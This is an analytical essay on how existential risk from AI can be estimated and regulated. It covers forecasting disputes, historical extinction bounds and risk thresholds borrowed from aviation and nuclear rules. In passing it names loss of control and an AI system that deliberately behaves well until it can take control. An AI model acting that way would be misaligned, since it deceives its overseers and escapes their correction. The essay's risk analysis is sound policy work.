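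He also estimated how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control, using classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold. His estimates ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. He concludes that existential risk, which is broader than extinction, should fall between his two sets of figures.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and it contains at least one error, since one of the published averages for AI systems so far is higher than the highest estimate that went into it. He also discusses the complaint that the method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which the two sides trade their favourite analogies. He answers that some analogies are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a fair defence of reference classes as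 a way to locate a disagreement. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance is probably thinking of the effect of humans on other species, and a critic can then ask whether AI is like a new species. But the method provides no way to decide between the analogies.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, objects to using deaths that AI has already caused as the reference class, because there are too few of them to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe current technology, while the concern is about systems that do not exist yet.

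### Two hundred thousand years of survival

For natural dangers, humanity does have a long record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has identified. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

P(survival to t) = e^(−μt).

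*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten, so this rate is a tighter but less certain upper limit. That limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year if we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago.

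Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that a long record of survival is still evidence, even though survivors would find a record of survival however dangerous the world had been. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years, the few lineages that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it very quickly, and their scientists would find a record of about 1,000 years instead of 200,000. In the simplest model of how humans became capable of studying their own past, correcting for survivorship bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. They find that the correction can be much larger if science takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they consider that implausible.

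The risk researcher Seth Baum makes a different criticism, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report in *Extinction of the human species*. He argues that a natural disaster that early humans survived might do more harm now, because modern civilisation depends on fragile systems they did not have.

A rate of 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 0.01 per cent in a century. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from all causes a 1 per cent chance by 2100. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all the risk comes from human activity, to which the natural record does not apply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. Under their formula and the same one-in-ten standard, surviving the four years since the release of ChatGPT rules out only yearly risks above about 44 per cent.

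### The argument against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reissued the piece in October 2026 with a new introduction, which describes current estimates as no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Their objection is specific to existential risk. They favour numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

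Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is induction from similar past events, but they think no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. In their view, we can't learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether people can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but think AI extinction has far less in common with past events than even the most unusual political events that forecasters handle.

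A deductive estimate relies on a trusted theory. Asteroids are the exception among extinction risks because scientists can combine theory with observation. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics gives the size that would cause a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting Earth in the coming century. Theory also helped in 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it, and the first test took place three years later.

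Even physics does not always give a precise answer. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that analyses of whether one particle collider could destroy the Earth gave probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. An estimate must also allow for a mistake in the theory. If a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 1 per cent, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this does not address loss of control.

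That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer. People are also unreliable with very small probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat tiny chances as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about the possibility.

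### Whether a track record could identify the best guessers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is not enough to justify trusting a forecaster's subjective estimates of rare events, because it cannot show whether the forecaster tends to exaggerate their probability. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, few events are rare enough for this habit to matter, and it barely worsens the forecaster's score when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95 per cent confidence that the other forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score.

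Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration would be even easier to detect. Someone who gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should see about ten of them happen, but if each really had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would.

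Organisers could therefore identify people who overestimate the probability of rare events, provided they asked enough questions about such events, but they could not show that someone with good judgement about dam failures and coups also has good judgement about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about scoring is weaker than they suggest, but their point about similarity holds.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. The logarithmic rule can penalise an answer that is too low far more than one that is too high, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should lean towards the top of their range. But a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent gets the best expected score by answering 0.505 per cent, which is both the average of the two figures and the correct probability for someone with those beliefs.

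Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about who makes the forecasts is more convincing. People may become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. However, Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a reasonable rule for lawmakers, but listing only the errors that push estimates up can't establish that the estimates are too high.

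They also argue on political grounds that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Restricting open models would burden particular companies and users, and the government would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

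### Replies from forecasters and other critics

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk potentially "negligible", which readers may take to mean anything from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Hickman reproduces the results of an old study in which 23 NATO officers gave very different meanings to phrases such as "almost certainly not". On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist. People may still disagree about whether a risk is large when it has a number, but without Khan's number her listeners could not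 have seen that they disagreed with her.

Numbers also make it possible to catch mistakes. Hickman imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1 per cent chance to a cyberattack that uses AI and shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1 per cent chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman does not mention the contradiction, but it supports her argument, since nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible" and "more concerned" instead of giving numbers.

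Consistency is a much weaker test than calibration, because estimates of one in a million and one in ten can each be consistent with all of the forecaster's other beliefs.

Hickman also defends estimates that change. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34 per cent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar case for regular surveys of existential risk in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Such surveys would show when experts became more worried. But economists can check each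 inflation forecast against the actual rate a year later, and the Ukraine forecasts could be checked within three months. A series of extinction forecasts would record changes in opinion without any such check on their accuracy.

A more serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide how much to spend and what to restrict, whether or not anyone has a reliable probability. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk and yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. He added that if policies have to make sense when the risk is negligible, they should also have to make sense when it is high.

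A break-even calculation shows what a government commits itself to when it decides. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and the government values each prevented death at $10 million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the measure is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by

10 billion / (10 million × 8.2 billion) ≈ 1 in 8 million.

A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the reduction is smaller than that, even if it never mentions a probability. Gowers reasons similarly when he writes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

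Almost any measure passes this calculation if someone claims that it lowers the risk by one in 8 million, and nobody can check such a claim. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this problem and compare it with Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. The same measure might instead raise the risk by one in 8 million, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer, and the calculation would then count just as strongly against it.

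The reply shows that governments cannot avoid weighing the risk, but it doesn't make any particular probability reliable enough to base policy on. Governments don't need an estimate for policies that help at any level of risk, such as reporting incidents or securing power grids. For a burdensome restriction such as a ban on open releases, the right decision may depend on whether the risk is 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would let the people burdened by a restriction demand a justification for it, but their critics can answer that the people who would suffer the harm are also entitled to a justification if governments decide not to act.

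Another reply is that a structured estimate lets critics attack individual steps. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI for an essay contest, and argued that averages mislead when estimates for each step differ by orders of magnitude. In the discussion of the essay, readers questioned why he had combined the numbers with a geometric mean, and why he had applied it to probabilities instead of odds.

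As with a panel's answers, the choice of average can make the result several times larger or smaller. Critics can correct this kind of error in the method, which they couldn't have done if they had been given only the figure of 1.6 per cent. But they can't correct the inputs in the same way, because each is still somebody's judgement.

Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* (2026) suggests a reasonable middle position of using percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence, unlike lottery odds. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, from the same autumn, is more hostile to the numbers but recommends examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each figure. This is easier when the figure is presented with the steps used to reach it.

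### Forecasters' record on AI so far

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because people can check them, but they warn that such forecasts need good definitions. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity as performance on graduate-level exams, and they thought that definition too narrow to matter much for policy.

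The 2022 tournament is the best test of this kind. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
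| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column and dividing one result by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts, far more than the 1.09 from ten quiet years. This calculation wrongly assumes that the four outcomes are independent, when one underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain all four. Each outcome alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

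The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such formulas do well under those conditions but would miss a sudden catastrophe.

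The Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A clear pattern would have been a reason to give the most accurate participants' opinions on long-run risk extra weight. The Institute could have missed a real relationship, because there were so few questions and most were not about AI. More questions will have answers in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

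A newer panel has made the same kind of mistake about AI. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

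A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's success rate on similar problems runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast was still badly wrong about the score, but the score is only a rough measure of how much better GPT-5.2 was than earlier models.

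A forecaster who underestimates AI's progress may also underestimate its risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. If these are the only two possibilities, an expert who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance should put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent. Raising that chance to 60 per cent would nearly double the risk, to 6.8 per cent, but this change is much smaller than the 170-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. Most of that gap must come from beliefs about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, which benchmark scores do not test.

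Some researchers therefore look for questions that will be answered sooner and are more closely connected to catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions, chosen for how much the answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. Another project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI systems to forecast disasters of different sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford, who describes the project, notes that people can observe the smaller losses and might learn from them about the larger ones. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

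Within a few years this project could show whether its forecasts of smaller disasters are calibrated. Extending that result to the largest disasters would require knowing how quickly probability falls with size, and assuming that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. A good record of forecasting fraud and software failures would be weak evidence about forecasts for an AI system that deliberately behaves well until it can take control.

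### Scoring answers when the outcome is unavailable

Reciprocal scoring, the method the 2022 tournament used for distant questions, rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the evidence for it. In one experiment, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. The researchers scored one group against the real answers, another by reciprocal scoring, and a third not at all. Forecasts were significantly more accurate with reciprocal scoring than with no scoring. They were only slightly less accurate than with scoring against the real answers, and that difference could have been due to chance. People in the two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

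According to the review, the participants had a stronger reason to be truthful than if they had been predicting the forecasts of people of similar skill. Reciprocal scoring also did well in a study of the effects of Covid-19 policies, where forecasters could find relevant data.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction. If research rarely changes anyone's mind, effort doesn't bring the groups closer to the right answer. And since the tournament's medians are now public, a participant in a new round might believe the risk is 5 per cent but expect the other group to repeat the published 0.38 per cent. That participant would earn more by answering 0.38 per cent, and the range of answers would narrow without anyone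 having learned anything.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to pay forecasters when nobody can verify the outcome. Participants report their probabilities one after another, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The organisers then pay all but a few participants according to how close they came to the final report. The final participant has the most information, so early participants do best by predicting what a better-informed person would conclude. In theory this rewards honest reports and combines what everybody knows. But the market can combine only the information that participants have, so if the last person to report knows no more about the chance of extinction than the first, it pays people for agreeing with each other.

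A panel of experts can also judge whether a forecast came true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that a majority of panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to a set definition. A vote makes it possible to score forecasts of a vague milestone, but the experts are then forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A similar vote might establish that a catastrophe had happened and that AI had caused it. If no catastrophe happened, however, a vote could not show how likely one had been, because a century without one would be likely whether the risk had been 0.1 or 10 per cent.

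## How much risk is acceptable

Governments may have to limit the risk from AI before anyone can show that an estimate of it is accurate. A risk threshold states the limit in this form:

P(harm of at least S within period T) ≤ p.

A regulator might require, for example, that the chance of an AI system causing 1,000 or more deaths (S) in a year (T) stay below 1 in 100,000 (p). It would also have to say which harms count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning but could leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. The regulator could also count only direct effects, such as deaths in an attack planned with a model, and exclude indirect ones, such as harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

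A limit with a narrower scope needs a lower p, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each at 30 in a million. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total.

### Limits in other industries

In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at this failure rate would have one such failure every 20 years on average. If it flew twice as many hours, it would have one every 10 years, although every aircraft would still meet the limit. Only a limit on the whole fleet's risk would prevent this increase.

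According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant operating for one year) and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These figures describe one person's chance of dying, so they do not directly limit the chance of a disaster. If 100,000 people near a plant each had a 1 in a million chance of dying because of it each year, an average of one person would die every ten years. That could mean single deaths about a decade apart, or one accident every 10,000 years that killed 1,000 people.

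Many regulators therefore set separate limits on societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people. These limits vary greatly, even for accidents that kill the same number of people.

| Rule for accidents that kill 1,000 people | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Netherlands, nuclear power | 1 in a billion | Same |
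| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The Dutch figure comes from a formula that allows an annual probability of 10⁻⁵ / N² for an accident with 10 × N deaths. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times less likely, which reflects a special aversion to large accidents. For an AI disaster with a million deaths, the formula would set a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and no one could show with existing risk models that a system met it.

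Limits can also set a different maximum severity for each range of probability. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has targets for the radiation dose a person on site could receive after a fault. The upper level is 20 millisieverts for faults that happen more than once in 1,000 years, 200 for faults between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 500 for rarer ones.

In many industries, operators must reduce any risk between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This approach began with a British law of 1974. An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a measure costs $30 million and would prevent one death, a benefit the regulator values at $10 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure, but ALARP might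 still require it, because a cost of three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. Critics say the principle is vague and can stifle innovation. Its advantage over a single cut-off is that operators who already meet the upper limit still have to improve.

Some regulators based their limits on risks that people already accept, such as driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Everyday behaviour is a doubtful guide for AI because people judge new risks differently. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. People see flying as more dangerous than driving, although it is not.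 An AI limit based on the risks people accept in cars could therefore be much looser than one based on what they demand of airlines.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they limit harm directly. Risk thresholds also let a developer measure different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths. A developer with only capability thresholds might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from biological weapons as from cyberattacks. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

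The main drawback of a fixed limit on risk is that risk estimates are unreliable, while tests of a model's abilities give much less uncertain results. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. This would make the estimate harder to manipulate, but it would also make links between the steps harder to account for.

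They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A developer's risk model gives these invented results:

| Share of test tasks the model completes | Added yearly chance of the attack |
|---|---|
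| 20% | 1 in a million |
| 40% | 5 in a million |
| 60% | 30 in a million |

The developer could require stronger safeguards for any model that completes 40 per cent of the tasks. Its staff would then only need to test each new model, without estimating the risk again. But if the estimates could be three times too low, a model that scored 40 per cent might add a risk of 15 in a million, which is over the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, until estimates improve. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically.

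Their approach requires someone to choose the risk threshold, which companies have mostly avoided doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one developer whose policy only implies how much risk it accepts, through its capability thresholds and a reference to "severe public safety risks". The evaluation recommends that the company state the greatest risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

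### What the Oxford meeting proposed

Caputo and colleagues propose several risk tiers instead of one cut-off. Their June 2025 memo, based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, gives an example with four: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. Assessors would place a system in a tier by estimating how likely and how severe its harms would be. In the memo's illustration, an 85 per cent chance of minor harm and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of minor harm and a 5 per cent chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. Where such estimates are impossible, assessors would write a harmful scenario and reserve the most severe tier for systems that could bring it about in full.

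The developer would classify a system before training it, by forecasting its abilities from the planned data and computing power, and so learn early whether it needed better protection against theft of the model. The developer would classify the system again during training, before release, and whenever a new way around its safeguards or a new group of attackers changed the risk. If attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer does.

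The memo also recommends safety buffers, so that a measurement error does not put a system in too low a tier. For example, if a tier's upper limit is 1 in 100,000 and estimates may be ten times too low, a system should enter that tier only if its estimated risk is below 1 in a million. Buffers should be larger when measurements are less accurate and when the possible harm is worse.

The memo reports a consensus at the meeting that the present division of work between companies, governments and outside evaluators is probably not the best one. It leaves open what should replace that division, how society should choose the cut-offs, and who should select the safeguards. Under a risk budget, a developer could choose any combination of safeguards that brought the system into an acceptable tier, which would give it a reason to invent cheaper and better ones. A regulator could instead prescribe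 safeguards for each tier. According to the memo, this might be preferable while the science is weak or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost and risk. Prescription seems safer for now, because a risk budget works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

### Dividing a limit between models

The limits discussed so far could apply to one system, but people are exposed to all AI systems at once. Suppose society tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes a million deaths. If fifty models share this limit equally, each may contribute

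1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 2 in a million a year.

Simple division works here because the probabilities are tiny and the example treats the models as independent. In practice, their risks may overlap or compound. A developer could also easily exploit equal shares by splitting one model into ten products and claiming ten allowances, so the regulator might have to give allowances to companies instead of models. When a fifty-first model arrived, each share would have to fall to 1.96 in a million. Developers could add safeguards to closed models to meet the smaller share, but not to open models already in circulation. The regulator would therefore need to keep part of the limit in reserve.

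Expert estimates of the current risk are far above this limit. The panel in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. At a constant rate, this is

1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) = 4.7 per cent a year,

or about 470 times the allowance for all AI and about 24,000 times one model's share. The study's definition of catastrophe also includes $100 billion in losses and grave damage to institutions, so the comparison is not exact. But even if only 1 per cent of the panel's probability concerned a million deaths, the risk would be nearly five times the limit.

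If the estimate were right and the whole 4.7 per cent were a risk of a million deaths, safeguards would have to remove 99.8 per cent of it to meet the limit. The panel expected ordinary mitigations to reduce the five-year risk only to 12 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent a year, which is still 250 times the limit. Refusing to approve one more model would make little difference. The government would have to stop most use of such systems until much better safeguards existed, or admit that it was accepting far more risk than its limit allowed.

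There are good reasons to distrust the estimate, but they do not show that the risk is below the limit. Even if the panel's figure were 100 times too high, the risk would be 4.7 times the limit. Experience could not settle the question either, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without such a disaster. A regulator could use the limit to choose capability thresholds and safety margins, but it could not honestly certify that AI as a whole had met it.

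Neil Thompson, who worked on the Delphi study, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that nuclear power or aviation would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable. Whether he is right depends on whether the limit applies to individual or societal risk. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year. If the catastrophe killed a million of the world's 8.2 billion people at random, each person's yearly chance of dying in it would be about 2.5 in a million, between the UK's two nuclear limits for individuals. Yet 2.1 per cent is about 210 times the level that the UK rule for dangerous substances treats as unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A limit for AI catastrophe therefore has to cover societal risk, because a limit on individual risk alone could permit disasters that no industry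 would accept.

### Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

Suppose a sceptic thinks a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe in its first year, and a concerned expert thinks the chance is 1 in 100. The model would bring $20 billion in benefits if the developer released it to everyone and $15 billion if it restricted access. Restrictions would remove 90 per cent of the risk. The table shows the benefits minus the expected harm. All the figures are invented.

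| Decision | If the sceptic is right | If the concerned expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $19.9 billion | −$80 billion |
| Restrict access | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Do not release | $0 | $0 |

A regulator that maximises expected value weights each column by the chance that its expert is right. Releasing the model to everyone is best only if the concerned expert has less than about a 5.5 per cent chance of being right. This method accounts for both opinions and the size of the benefits, but the answer depends on those weights, which the regulator cannot check. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions where uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to quantify.

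A precautionary regulator gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome. In this example, it would restrict access, because that gives the best result if the concerned expert is right. A stricter regulator would forbid release if catastrophe was a credible possibility. Campaigners for AI "red lines" take a similar approach, which Jackson and colleagues trace to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. Strict precaution avoids arguments about small probabilities, but it can't settle the decision if releasing and withholding a model could both lead to catastrophe. Withholding a model might, for instance, leave hospitals and power companies without the best defence against attacks that use other models.

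Robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, tests each option against many possible futures and looks for one that does reasonably well in most of them. One way is to calculate regret, the difference between an option's result and the best result available in that future. The maximum regret is $85 billion for releasing to everyone, about $20 billion for not releasing and about $5 billion for restricting access. But if restrictions removed only half of the risk, restricting access would lose $35 billion in the concerned expert's case, and not releasing would have the smallest maximum regret. The regulator would therefore need to find out how well the restrictions work before approving the model. Ziosi and colleagues say that the suitability of such methods for frontier AI is still largely untested.

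The regulator could instead require the developer to prove that the model is safe. If the limit were 2 in a million, the restricted model would meet it under the sceptic's estimate of 1 in a million but exceed it under the concerned expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000. The developer could not release the model until it had evidence that the sceptic was right. This puts the work on the company that knows most about the model and profits from it. The developer would normally present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

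Safety cases work best for mature technologies with well-understood faults. They cannot rule out dangers that nobody has identified, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may create a false sense of safety. If the risk limit is very low, requiring a safety case could amount to a ban, because no available evidence would be strong enough to show that the risk is below the limit. A ban may be right when the possible harm is very large and irreversible. For smaller harms that society could repair, a ban would be excessive, and expected value or ALARP would be a better rule.

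### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Three MIRI writers, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, argue that AI developers assume in their frameworks that the risk is acceptable, without showing why. Their essay, which does not claim to speak for the whole institute, reviews policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dating from March 2025 or earlier. In these policies, no company stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

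The critics object most strongly to how the companies treat gaps in their knowledge. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. The companies also concentrated on dangers they could foresee. Anthropic's policy, for example, left very persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough. The same policy required a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed substantial risk. The critics point out that the company could not make that case for persuasion without estimating the risk.

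A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding a low limit would be. Suppose 10 per cent of new models have a dangerous ability, tests miss it 5 per cent of the time, and each model released by mistake has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The average risk per model is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 50 in a million,

which is 25 times a share of 2 in a million. To meet that share, the tests could miss only 0.2 per cent of dangerous models. A developer would need to test about 1,500 models known to be dangerous, without missing one, to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Nobody has so many to test.

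The critics want companies to publish their estimate of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they will accept. They argue that mature industries quantify uncertainty even when the numbers are guesses. The critics' own view that an extinction-scale disaster is very likely also depends on judgement, so it needs the same scrutiny. Their objection to the frameworks does not depend on that view, because even someone who thinks the risk is small should want to know how a company decided it was acceptable.

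### The cost of forgone benefits

A strict limit can also cause deaths if it delays a useful system. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to prevent 50,000 deaths a year. If its yearly chance of causing a million deaths were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year, and a ban would be very hard to defend. If the chance were 4.7 per cent, the expected loss would be 47,000 lives, almost equal to the benefit. This comparison works less well for extinction, because a delayed treatment can still help people later, while extinction is permanent. A regulator might therefore reasonably demand a much larger margin of safety.

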